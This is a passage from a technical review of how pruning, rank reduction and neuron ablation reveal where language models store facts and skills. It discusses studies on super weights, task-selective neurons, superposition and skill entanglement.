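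One hypothesis is that a matrix often encodes several conflicting answers, which combine into a bland word when all the terms are present. Rank reduction mostly recovered facts that appear rarely in GPT-J's training data, which fits the idea that weakly learned answers are easy to override. It also made the model more consistent across paraphrases of questions it had already answered correctly.

The experiment doesn't prove that "French" was stored in the small terms, because the rest of the model was still running. Earlier layers could have established that the answer was a language, and even which languages were likely. Sharma and colleagues report that removing the layer can work better than keeping its matrix at full rank, though not as well as using the low-rank version. Much of the right answer must then come from elsewhere in the model. Pruning demotes the right answer in some models,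 but here it moved an answer that was already available to the top.

Setting the smallest weights in GPT-J's late MLPs to zero also raised CounterFact accuracy, so the gains were not specific to removing singular values. Reducing the rank of the input matrix slightly raised GPT-J's perplexity on general text, from 4.8 to 5.0, so the discarded terms did contribute something to ordinary prediction. Sharma and colleagues make no claim about where facts are stored.

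### Maps learned by training a mask

LASER weakens one matrix and leaves the others intact. *PATCH* (Hourri, Mozaffari and Dehnavi, 2025) instead distributes a fixed number of weights across all the matrices. It divides every matrix into tiles of 128 × 128 weights. Each tile either stays dense, keeping all its weights, or becomes sparse, losing two of every four consecutive weights, so a fully sparse model loses 50% of its weights. This pattern is semi-structured because it is regular enough for some chips to exploit but removes no complete row or column.

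The method keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a score for each tile on about two billion tokens of general text. The training minimises

prediction loss + λ₁ · |share of weights kept − target| − λ₂ · share of squared weight size kept

The second term applies the target to the model as a whole, not to individual matrices, and the third favours keeping large weights. The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ control the strength of these terms.

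Hourri and colleagues published matrix-level maps for Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B at removal targets of 25%, 35% and 45%. In all three models, most of the removal came from the gate, up and down matrices of the MLPs. The key and value matrices stayed almost completely dense, and in Qwen they lost nothing at any target. Among the attention matrices, the query matrix lost the most, and the output matrix lost a moderate amount at the higher targets. The split between attention and MLPs was stable when they repeated the training on Qwen and Llama with different random seeds.

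### Why key and value matrices could stay dense

It is tempting to conclude that attention holds something essential and that the MLPs are mostly redundant. But size accounts for much of the pattern. The dimensions of Qwen2.5 0.5B give these numbers of tiles in each layer:

| Matrices | Tiles | Share of the layer's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, up and down together | 798 | 87.7% |
| Query | 49 | 5.4% |
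| Output | 49 | 5.4% |
| Key | 7 | 0.8% |
| Value | 7 | 0.8% |

Because of their size, the MLPs would still supply about 88% of the removed weights if the sparse tiles were chosen at random. But size doesn't explain why the key and value matrices lose no weights. Removing 45% of the weights requires making 90% of the tiles sparse, and a random selection would include about 90% of the key and value tiles.

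Shared heads may explain this. Each layer of Qwen2.5 0.5B has 14 query heads but only two key and two value heads, each with 64 entries. One tile of the key matrix spans both key heads, so making it sparse affects all 14 query heads, while making a query tile sparse affects only two. Key and value tiles could be more sensitive for this reason alone, even if they store no facts.

GPT-J fits this explanation, because its heads don't share keys or values and its attention matrices tolerated severe rank reduction. But that experiment weakened one matrix at a time and measured factual answers, so the two maps differ in more than whether heads share keys and values. A better test would be to apply PATCH to a model whose heads don't share them, such as Llama 2 7B, and publish the map for each matrix.

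The training objective matters too. Hourri and colleagues chose the tiles to preserve the prediction of general text, so the mask protects whatever ordinary prediction needs, and the same mask serves every task. They also tested masks from an earlier method, MaskLLM, in two ways: with all the matrices sparse, and with only the MLPs sparse. The scores are averages over eight tasks:

| Model | Perplexity, all sparse | Perplexity, MLPs sparse | Accuracy, all sparse | Accuracy, MLPs sparse |
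|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 15.22 | 14.54 | 39.33 | 39.34 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12.93 | 12.13 | 41.04 | 41.36 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 12.82 | 12.10 | 41.84 | 42.39 |

Restoring the attention weights improved text prediction in all three models but hardly changed accuracy, and it made no real difference to accuracy in Qwen. The attention weights that PATCH protects seem to matter more for the training objective than for these tasks.

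Removing 25% of Qwen's weights reduced accuracy from 47.7% to 30.9% on MMLU, but only from 64.5% to 62.8% on ARC-Easy. The model lost 74% of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU and 4% on ARC-Easy. Hourri and colleagues describe this as greater damage to knowledge-intensive tasks. Most of the removed weights came from MLPs, so the result is compatible with MLPs storing facts. However, ARC-Easy also requires factual knowledge, and MMLU depends on matching answers to letters, so the drop on MMLU could have another cause.

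### Sensitivity across depth

The PATCH masks also varied by depth, removing the most from the middle layers and much less from the last ones. The amount removed from the first layers differed between models. In *Maximum Redundancy Pruning*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) pruned one layer at a time in several models, including Llama 2 and Meta's older OPT family, and measured the change in perplexity on Wikipedia text. They found a related pattern, with sensitivity loosely following a U shape, high in the first and last layers and low in the middle. These measurements are for whole layers, so they cannot show which matrix is responsible.

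The size of the effect depends heavily on the pruning method. When Gao and colleagues used Wanda to remove 60% of one layer of Llama 2 7B as scattered weights, perplexity rose by between 0.01 and 0.20, depending on the layer. With structured pruning, it rose by between 0.24 and about 680. The ranking of layers by sensitivity also changed when they replaced Wanda with a rule based only on the size of the weights. They report a reversal rate of 21% for this model, so any profile of sensitivity by depth partly reflects the pruning rule.

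The U shape is also a result about predicting text, and it does not carry over fully to other tasks. Gao and colleagues measured the average loss of accuracy on seven tests of common sense, reading and science after pruning four different layers of Llama 2 7B with Wanda:

| Layer pruned | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 0.18 points |
| 2 | 0.95 points |
| 10 | 1.39 points |
| 31 (last) | 2.15 points |

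The first layer was the least sensitive of the four, whereas the U shape would make it one of the most sensitive. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that deleting the first layer is catastrophic, because a pruned layer can still roughly perform its function.

The last layers can be sensitive even though LASER improved factual answers by reducing late MLPs, because the two experiments measured different things. A late MLP that makes common words more likely would help with ordinary text, where the next word is often "the", but hurt on a test where the next word must be a name or a language. Removing part of that MLP would then raise both perplexity and factual accuracy, as happened in GPT-J.

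### When one weight can disable a model

The most extreme known sensitivity is to the removal of certain single weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu et al. (2024) found that removing one weight from a model with billions of them can raise perplexity a thousandfold and reduce accuracy to chance. They call such a weight a super weight.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had identified:

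| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo 7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Mistral's single weight cannot store the model's knowledge of school science. In the usual 16-bit format, a weight can take at most 65,536 values, which is far too little information to answer thousands of different questions. Removing it also ruins ordinary text prediction, so it fails any specificity control. OLMo 7B almost completely lost the ability to predict text but kept about 73% of its above-chance accuracy on ARC-Easy, so much of the information behind those answers must have survived.

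Research on massive activations explains what these weights do. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that a few entries in a model's vectors can be 100,000 times larger than the others and stay nearly the same whatever the input. They concluded that these entries act as bias terms, constants that a model adds regardless of its input. Subramanian and colleagues report that Yu and colleagues traced such large entries to super weights in the MLPs' down matrices. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) traces those in Llama 2 to one neuron in an early MLP. The neuron's down row passes its very large output into the residual stream.

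Massive activations mostly occur at the first token or at punctuation-like separators. Many attention heads then give most of their weight to that token, which is called an attention sink. A head can place unneeded attention on the sink, which adds little to the head's output. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), massive activations do not form if the model has explicit bias terms instead. This is good evidence that they provide a constant rather than store knowledge about the world.

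It is less clear how many models have super weights. Subramanian and colleagues set the largest weights to zero in five further models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, found no effect, and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. But Yu and colleagues had looked for weights that cause activation spikes, not for the largest weights. Size is evidently a poor guide, since the largest weights in the Qwen model were bigger than those in OLMo 1B and removing them had no effect. The five models may have super weights elsewhere.

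Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text through OLMo 1B, and the same nine weights were among those producing the largest spikes every time. Setting a component to zero is most misleading when the component supplies a constant like this, as in the earlier example of a head that always adds the same vector. If a map shows that an early down matrix is indispensable, the experimenter can remove it again but leave any super weights in place. If the damage disappears, the matrix was supplying a constant that the rest of the model relies on.

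## Removing neurons selected for one task

Super weights serve every task, so removing them reveals little about where a particular ability is located. The best evidence for localised knowledge comes from experiments that find the neurons most active on one task, remove them, and check whether the model keeps its other abilities.

### Separating code from general text

Pochinkov first tried this as a test of modularity, the extent to which separate parts of a network handle separate tasks. In those early experiments, MLP neurons looked more specific to a task than attention heads did. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, then turned the approach into a method for unlearning, which means removing an unwanted ability from a trained model. Their selective pruning uses two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of the ability to remove, and the retain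 set represents what the model should keep. Each neuron receives a score:

score = average |activation| on the forget set / (average |activation| on the retain set + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron with an average activation of 0.6 on code and 0.1 on general text scores about 6. Pochinkov and Schoots removed the 2% of MLP neurons with the highest scores, rescored the rest and repeated this until none were left.

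The main test used computer code as the forget set and the Pile, a large collection of general text with most of the code filtered out, as the retain set. Accuracy was the share of cases in which the model's most probable next token was correct. In OPT 6.7B, pruning that reduced accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced it on general text by about 20%. When the loss on general text was limited to 5%, the loss on code was about 35%. The damage therefore fell mainly on code, but pruning did not fully separate the two abilities. Python was even harder to separate from other programming languages.

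They also compared MLP neurons with attention neurons, the single entries of the vector that a head passes to its output matrix. The table gives the largest difference between the accuracy lost on code and on general text:

| Model | Removing MLP neurons | Removing attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica 1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa 355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |

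Pythia is the only one of the four models that was trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to create spare copies and make abilities harder to separate, but the results suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised. The models differ in other ways too, so this is only a hypothesis.

Next-token accuracy on code includes predicting brackets and indentation, so Pochinkov and Schoots leave open whether they removed knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle the format of code. They also did not test how much retraining would restore the ability.

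### Neurons selective for mathematics or programming

*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to models that already specialise in one task. It used the mathematics and programming versions of Qwen2.5, each in sizes of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The target prompts were 800 GSM8K problems for the mathematics models and 800 Python requests for the programming models. The contrasting "distractor" prompts came from two other tasks, everyday conversation and answering questions about a passage.

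They recorded the absolute activation of every MLP neuron, averaged it over the tokens of each prompt and calculated

selectivity = (average on target prompts − average on distractor prompts) / (σ + ε)

where σ is the neuron's standard deviation across all the prompts. If a neuron averages 0.8 on mathematics and 0.5 on the distractors, with a standard deviation of 0.2, its selectivity is 1.5. The activations come only from the prompts, so a neuron that becomes active while the model works out its answer could receive a low score.

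Siam and colleagues then removed the same share of neurons from every layer, starting with the least selective. These are the accuracies on GSM8K for the mathematics models and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for the others:

| Least selective neurons removed | Mathematics 7B | Mathematics 1.5B | Programming 7B | Programming 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 62.8 |
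| 10% | 92.2 | 82.1 | 79.3 | 45.1 |
| 15% | 89.2 | 76.5 | 74.4 | 38.4 |
| 20% | 85.7 | 68.9 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
| 35% | 57.9 | 22.4 | 43.3 | 6.7 |

The paper places a threshold at 15% to 20% of neurons removed, beyond which accuracy falls faster and the models more often repeat themselves or fail to end their answers. The accuracies fit this only loosely. The larger mathematics model had its steepest drop, 14 points, between 25% and 30%, while the smaller programming model lost 15 points when the first 5% of its neurons were removed. Repetition changed more clearly, affecting 2% of the larger mathematics model's answers at 10% removal, 28% at 20% and nearly all at 30%. Many of these answers were correct before the repetition began, which is why accuracy at 30% was still 69%.

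Removing random neurons did more harm than removing the least selective ones in every model and at every level, with two random seeds. The selectivity score therefore contains information about which neurons the task needs.

Reverse pruning, which removes the most selective neurons first, brought the models close to failure after they lost about 5% of their neurons. At about 10%, they lost all accuracy on the target task and often wrote nonsense. By contrast, the larger mathematics model kept nearly all its accuracy when it lost the least selective tenth of its neurons.

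A tenth of the neurons is still a large set, about 54,000 in the 7B models (1,920 in each of 28 layers). Any localisation here is to a type of neuron rather than a place in the network, although the selective neurons were not evenly distributed. Early layers responded mostly to the distractors and middle layers more to the target task. Later layers also responded more to the target in the mathematics models, but were mixed in the programming models.

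### How much fine-tuning restores

Siam and colleagues fine-tuned the models that had lost their least selective neurons, using two passes through about 7,000 examples of the target task. These are the results with 35% removed:

| Model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics 7B | 57.9 | 73.8 | 44% |
| Mathematics 1.5B | 22.4 | 51.3 | 47% |
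| Programming 7B | 43.3 | 68.3 | 59% |
| Programming 1.5B | 6.7 | 31.1 | 43% |

Fine-tuning also taught the models to end their answers. The larger mathematics model had repeated itself in nearly all of its answers, and after fine-tuning it did so in 18%. As in the earlier healing experiments, some of the gain may come from new learning rather than from repairing the damage done by pruning.

The recovery is weak evidence about whether mathematics is localised, because these models had kept their most selective neurons. Fine-tuning the models that collapsed under reverse pruning would be more informative. If they recovered quickly on a few examples, the remaining neurons probably already held much of what the task requires. If they needed as much training as a model learning mathematics for the first time, the removed neurons were probably hard to replace.

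### Specific to one task or important to everything?

If a model fails at a task after a few components are removed, that doesn't show the components were specific to the task. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models for the smallest sets of units whose removal would ruin text prediction. Disabling seven units in Llama 3.3 70B reduced its scores to zero on all seven benchmarks they tried, which covered knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction-following.

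Most of these units were entries in the output of an MLP's down matrix, so they are not neurons in the sense used here. Disabling the 1,000 top-ranked neurons of Llama 3.2 1B raised perplexity from 18 to 307, but disabling four of the critical units raised it to about 1.6 million. Disabling any three of those four raised it to 25 at most, so testing the units one at a time would have made them all look unimportant.

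Removing ordinary MLP neurons can cause the same problem. Pochinkov and Schoots used selective pruning to make Llama 2 7B less toxic, with toxic comments as the forget set. Removing 0.5% of the MLP neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons eliminated the toxic outputs and lowered MMLU accuracy only from 33.6% to 33.0%. A second removal of the same size reduced MMLU accuracy to zero and raised perplexity above 100,000. Evidently, a neuron that scores high for one kind of text can still be essential to all kinds. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect the second step removed neurons with very large activations, which would fit the earlier findings about massive activations.

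Siam and colleagues ran a specificity control. They gave the pruned models 200 passage questions and 200 conversation prompts as distractors, and used automatic measures of similarity in meaning to compare the answers with those of the full model. At 10% reverse pruning, performance on the target task was almost gone, but the answers to the distractors remained fairly similar. Removing the least selective neurons had the opposite effect, changing the distractor answers most. A general breakdown would have damaged both kinds of task, so this is good evidence that the neurons differ in function.

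The control has three weaknesses:

- Similarity in meaning is not accuracy. An answer with the wrong date can be very similar to one with the right date.
- The control tasks are the same two that Siam and colleagues used to calculate selectivity. Reverse pruning spares neurons that are active on these tasks, so an unrelated third task might have suffered more.
- They did not use programming as a control for the mathematics models, or the reverse, because the two skills may share underlying structure. The selective neurons might therefore serve numerals, symbols or step-by-step answers generally.

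The models wrote nonsense after reverse pruning, which also makes it unclear what they had lost. The first-token arithmetic test that Shrestha and colleagues used on models with missing layers would help, because it does not require a long answer.

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, used a stricter control, although they removed individual weights rather than whole neurons. They scored each weight with Wanda, which multiplies the weight's size by the activity of its input, and summed the scores over 500 examples. In each layer, they selected the weights that scored highest on mathematics, excluding any that also scored highly on a test of reading or general knowledge.

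Removing all the top-scoring weights for mathematics made the models fail at everything, so the filtering was essential. When only the filtered set was removed, five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters lost their mathematical ability, but their other scores fell about as much as after removing the same number of random weights. In Llama 3.2 1B, the filtered set contained only 1.5% to 1.8% of the weights.

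Christ and colleagues also tested the pruned models on eight tasks that they had not used to choose the weights. Performance collapsed on the three mathematical tasks but mostly held up on the other five. This result addresses the second weakness of the neuron experiment and is the strongest evidence of localisation in this group of studies. The weights were spread roughly evenly over the layers, which Christ and colleagues take as a sign that models distribute mathematics throughout their depth. However, the even spread is partly a result of their method, which started with the same share of weights from every layer.

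Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, repeated the method on three models in English, German, French and Hindi. They excluded quantitative subjects from MMLU so that weights useful for mathematics would not count as general. Removing the selected weights again lowered scores on GSM8K much more than on MMLU or reading comprehension.

They then removed random portions of the selected set. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the share removed, and it hardly mattered which weights were removed. This differs from the sudden collapse that Qin and colleagues found, and suggests that even within a small, task-specific set, many weights each contribute a little to mathematics.

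In one odd case, removing about 16,000 weights from Qwen3 4B raised its English GSM8K score substantially under strict scoring, which requires a set answer format, but only slightly under lenient scoring. The pruned model had mainly become better at copying the format of the examples in its prompt.

### Choosing new neurons for each prompt

The studies above choose one set of neurons to remove for a whole task. DART, the method Tyagi, Cen and colleagues present in *DART-ing Through the Drift* (2026), can instead choose a new set when the topic of the text changes. It adds up each neuron's squared activations over a stretch of the current text, keeps the neurons with the highest totals in each layer, and temporarily switches off the rest. The share it keeps varies between layers.

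With 70% of its MLP neurons switched off, Llama 3.1 8B kept about 73% of its above-chance accuracy on HellaSwag but only 22% on MMLU. To see whether the model relies on different neurons for different subjects, Tyagi and colleagues switched off half the neurons of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used prompts of up to 200 tokens from one MMLU subject to choose the neurons to keep, then tested the model on 20 subjects.

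In most cases, a model did best on a subject when the neurons were selected using prompts from that subject. But neurons selected with high school mathematics prompts also worked well for college mathematics, statistics, accounting and econometrics. Those selected with abstract algebra prompts did at least as well on formal logic and college computer science as neurons selected with prompts from those subjects. Neurons selected with prompts on marketing, world history and international law also worked fairly well for other subjects.

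The larger model had a greater advantage on the matching subject, which Tyagi and colleagues attribute to larger models separating knowledge more clearly. But prompts from a subject also contain its vocabulary and style of question, so the chosen neurons may help the model read the questions rather than recall the facts. Some MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, and small differences on these maps could easily be noise.

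A writing test by Tyagi and colleagues illustrates how much the choice of neurons depends on the topic. They asked a model for a paragraph on electric cars and then one on Italian food. When they switched off half the neurons early in the first paragraph, the model finished writing about cars but then produced only repeated headings about food. If they switched the neurons back on at token 400, it wrote a coherent paragraph about food. When they waited until token 500, it did not recover, presumably because the repetitive text it had already written led to more repetition. Missing neurons therefore did not cause all of the failure. The test used only one prompt.

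### Two opposite readings of tolerance

Tyagi and colleagues also switched off 70% of the neurons in one layer of Llama 3.2 3B at a time. This tended to do harm in early layers but often did none in later layers. High school biology scores often improved, but world history scores consistently fell. They conclude that biology knowledge is concentrated in a small set of neurons and that world history knowledge is spread over many.

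Siam and colleagues also conclude that information is concentrated, but from the opposite observation, that their models collapsed after a small removal. They interpret tolerance in their larger models as a sign of redundancy. Tyagi and colleagues reason similarly to explain why MMLU scores fall more than scores on general tests. They suggest that specialised knowledge occupies few neurons and is therefore easily lost.

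An invented layer with six neurons shows how these readings can fit together. Suppose that every neuron has the same standard deviation, so that selectivity depends only on the difference in activation:

| Neuron | Activation on biology | Activation on other text | Difference | Squared activation on biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
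| D | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.36 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| F | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.01 |

Selective pruning, as Siam and colleagues define it, removes half the layer by cutting neurons D, E and F, which have the smallest differences. To remove the same number, DART cuts C, E and F, which have the smallest squares. Reverse pruning of a single neuron removes B.

If the model needs only neurons A and B to answer biology questions, it will still answer them after losing either set of three neurons, but it will fail without B. The first result shows that the remaining neurons are sufficient, and the second shows that B is necessary. Both results then suggest that the ability is concentrated in a few neurons, and they are compatible because the experimenters removed different neurons.

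Now suppose that any two of the six neurons are enough. The model again survives both removals of three neurons, but it also survives without B. Tolerance alone therefore can't distinguish concentrated from redundant knowledge. Removing three neurons at random would help, because the redundant model always survives, while the concentrated one survives only if A and B both remain, which happens in 4 of the 20 possible cases.

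Tolerance of pruning also doesn't show that the remaining neurons are specific to the task. DART keeps neuron A because it is active on biology text, even though it is almost as active on other text. Performance on biology could depend on a few neurons that every other subject also needs, in which case the knowledge would be concentrated but not localised.

The fall in world history scores is also ambiguous. It could mean that many weakly active neurons each contribute, as Tyagi and colleagues believe. But none of the activation-based scores includes the length of a neuron's row in the down matrix, which also determines how much the neuron adds to the residual stream. If C's row were ten times as long as B's, C would add a vector 3.75 times as long as B's, yet DART would remove C and keep B. World history questions in MMLU also include passages, so the fall may reflect poorer reading comprehension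 rather than widely distributed facts.

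## Skills that pruning does not separate cleanly

Removing the neurons most active on one task usually harms other abilities too. When Pochinkov and Schoots removed neurons selected for code, for example, accuracy on general text also fell. A better way of choosing neurons might have avoided this, or the model may contain no set of neurons that serves code alone. Two studies from 2025 provide strong evidence that skills share neurons. Michaud and colleagues pruned small networks whose skills they had designed, so they knew what each network could do. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, pruned language models separately for 174 datasets and compared what remained.

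### Why one neuron can serve several skills

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Pruning such a neuron could affect how the model handles all four.

Elhage and colleagues developed one explanation, called superposition, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network that needs to represent more features (properties of its input) than it has neurons can give each feature a pattern of activity across several neurons. The patterns overlap, so features that occur together interfere with one another, but this causes little trouble if each feature is rare.

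An invented example shows how two neurons can represent three features:

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Later layers detect a feature by taking the dot product of the current activations and that feature's row. When only B is present, B scores about 1 and the other two score −0.5, which distinguishes B from them. If A and B occur together, their activations sum to (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each score only 0.5.

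Suppose we want to remove B and keep A and C. Deleting neuron 2 leaves B and C with the same activation, −0.5, which makes them indistinguishable. Deleting neuron 1 removes A, while B still scores 0.75. No choice of neurons removes B alone, even though B has a definite pattern.

Michaud and colleagues note two possible causes besides superposition. A network's design may give it no reason to line up features with single neurons, and polysemantic neurons may also arise by accident. Real networks often contain polysemantic and cleanly interpretable neurons in the same layer, according to *Toy Models of Superposition*, and the neurons in the first MLP of a language model are often extremely polysemantic. We therefore expect pruning to separate skills partly, as it did with code and general text.

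### A toy task with known skills

In a language model, nobody knows in advance where one skill ends and another begins. Michaud and colleagues avoided this problem with a task they call compositional multitask sparse parity. The input is a string of zeros and ones, divided into control bits and task bits. Each control bit has its own fixed set of task bits. When one control bit is on, the network must output 0 if its task bits contain an even number of ones and 1 if they contain an odd number. When several control bits are on, the network must apply the same rule to all of their task bits together.

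In this small example, the first control bit goes with task bits 1 and 4, and the second with task bits 2 and 3:

| Control bits | Task bits | Bits that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | 1 0 1 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 | 1 0 1 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |

Each control bit defines a simple skill, and turning on several defines a combined skill. Combined skills are very hard to learn directly. In one experiment with four simple skills, 27 of 40 networks learned the combination when their training also covered the simple skills. None of 40 learned it when trained on the combination alone, even after two billion examples. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network first computes the simple parities and then combines them.

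Combined skills are hard to learn from scratch, so if a pruned network quickly regains one, some of the original mechanism must have survived.

### Pruning for one skill leaves another partly intact

For the pruning experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on six simple skills and two combined skills, each made of three simple ones. The combined skills, called red and blue here, use different control bits and different task bits, so a network could in principle keep them completely separate.

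The researchers tried to keep the networks' skill on red and remove their skill on blue. They ranked the neurons by their ablation scores on red and deleted them from the lowest score upward. The networks were small enough that the researchers could measure the effect of every removal directly. Accuracy on red fell quickly as neurons were deleted, but 1,000 steps of further training on red restored it even in networks that had lost many more neurons than it took to cause the drop.

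Some networks were stripped of as many neurons as possible while still being able to recover 98% accuracy on red. A small amount of additional training often restored some of their performance on blue as well, so the neurons kept for red still held part of the mechanism for blue. The scores of individual neurons also showed this overlap, since some neurons mattered for most of the skills, across both families.

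The overlap varied widely with the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. Michaud and colleagues tried five seeds at each of five network widths, and in some networks, pruning for red permanently removed blue. The task was the same every time, so the task itself does not force red and blue to share neurons. A shortage of neurons is also unlikely to fully explain the overlap. Michaud and colleagues point out that ordinary training does not favor confining a skill to particular neurons.

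Michaud and colleagues' pruning rule may exaggerate the overlap between the skills. It scores each neuron only by how much it matters for red, so a neuron that serves both skills can rank as high as one that serves red alone. A score that also penalized importance for blue might have separated the skills better. The researchers acknowledge that their strategy is simple and that a more sophisticated one might succeed.

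Language models also seem to differ in how entangled their knowledge is. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares models on the same data with the same three unlearning algorithms. With each algorithm, the less entangled models had a better trade-off between forgetting the unwanted knowledge and retaining the rest.

### Moving a skill into fewer neurons

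If training gives a network no reason to keep a skill in a few neurons, an experimenter can add one. Michaud and colleagues used a penalty called group lasso, which changes the quantity that training minimises to

loss on the wanted skill + λ · Σ √(sum of the neuron's squared weights)

The sum runs over all neurons, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root is the length of a neuron's list of weights. Two neurons with lengths 3 and 4 add 7 to the sum, while two with lengths 5 and 0 add only 5, although the squared weights total 25 in both cases. The penalty is therefore lower for a few strong neurons than for many weaker ones, and it pushes the weights of unneeded neurons to exactly zero.

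After 10,000 steps of training on red with this penalty, the network's connections had become sparse. The researchers could remove more neurons without losing red, and they could not recover blue at any level of pruning.

This training contained no examples of blue, so nothing pushed the network to keep it. Group lasso made red easier to isolate partly by erasing everything else, which is different from sorting a general model's skills into separate neurons. But the result does show how compact a skill can become. In another experiment, Michaud and colleagues started with an image classifier that had 2,400 hidden neurons and recognised all ten handwritten digits. With pruning and further training, they consistently produced networks with fewer than 25 hidden neurons that recognised the even digits with 97% accuracy.

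Other methods assign knowledge to chosen parameters during the original training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes one with three steps:

1. Examples of the knowledge that developers may later want to remove update only a designated set of parameters.
2. On some of the other examples, the designated parameters are switched off, so the model learns to work without them.
3. After training, the developers set the designated parameters to zero.

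Researchers can also test localisation methods by controlling where a model stores knowledge. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that they usually lack a ground truth. If they use one method to define the right answer, they can only judge other methods by whether they agree with it. *LACUNA* instead fixes the location before training the model on the data.

Fine-tuning a network with a sparsity penalty can localise a skill to a few neurons, even if the skill was spread over many neurons in the original network. A map of skills made after such training therefore describes only the fine-tuned network.

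### Pruning a language model for Python

Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama 3.2 1B while trying to preserve its ability to predict Python code. This time they used the gradient estimate of the ablation score, which can be badly wrong because it assumes the loss changes linearly as a weight is reduced to zero. Suppose the loss is (w − 1)² and training has brought the weight w to 1. The slope there is 0, so the estimated effect of removing the weight is 0, but setting it to zero raises the loss from 0 to 1.

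The researchers checked the estimates against real removals on one batch of Python code. The logarithms of the estimated and true scores had a correlation of 0.80 for MLP neurons but only 0.05 for entries of the residual stream. Removing one of these entries deletes every weight that reads from it or writes to it, in every layer, which is probably too large a change for a linear estimate to capture.

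Pruning even a small share of the model's neurons quickly raised its loss. Training with a group lasso penalty made the rise gentler but slightly worsened the model's performance before pruning. It seemed more efficient overall to prune without the penalty and then train the model further on Python code to recover performance.

Most surprisingly, Michaud and colleagues found that pruning at random could work almost as well as pruning by score once the models had healed. In one comparison, they removed half the neurons and a fifth of the residual stream's entries, choosing either those with the lowest estimated scores or a random set. The randomly pruned model was worse at first, but by the time healing had brought the model pruned by score back to the original loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301. They conclude that the model's neurons do not seem to divide into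 Python and non-Python ones, at least not in a way their method can find.

If Python prediction depended on a small set of irreplaceable neurons, randomly removing half the neurons would destroy about half of that set. Python prediction recovered quickly, which is evidence against strict localisation. However, the tie between random and score-based removal is less informative than it seems, because the estimated scores for the residual stream had almost no relation to the true ones. That part of the score-based removal was therefore already close to random. Healing also hides differences between removals, as it did in the experiments with whole layers.

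The scores also measured only how much each neuron mattered for Python. A neuron that helps with all text could rank above one that helps only with Python, so the ranking was not designed to find specialised neurons. Methods that compare two kinds of text do find differences. For example, Siam and colleagues made specialised models collapse by removing their most selective neurons. Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned language models only on Python, a limitation they acknowledge, so the experiment can't show whether other abilities survived too.

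### Linking skills to weight matrices

Michaud and colleagues examined a few skills closely, while Bhandari and colleagues looked for a pattern across 53 skills taken from cognitive science. These skills fall into four categories: memory (including attention), executive function (such as planning and reasoning), language and social cognition. Bhandari's team studied three models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna, another variant.

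They collected 174 sets of multiple-choice questions, including ones from MMLU. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, listed the skills needed for each of up to 100 questions per set. The researchers then pruned each model separately for each dataset with LLM-Pruner, a structured method that estimates how much the loss on a dataset would change if it removed particular weights. They examined how much of each weight matrix remained, and calculated

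importance of a matrix for a dataset = (1 − |change in accuracy|) × share of its weights kept

Suppose pruning for one dataset keeps 80% of a matrix and lowers the model's accuracy by 0.10. The importance of the matrix for that dataset is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. If GPT-3.5 listed "reasoning" for 60 of the questions, the dataset adds 60 × 0.72 = 43.2 to the strength of the link between reasoning and that matrix. The total strength is the sum of the contributions from all 174 datasets.

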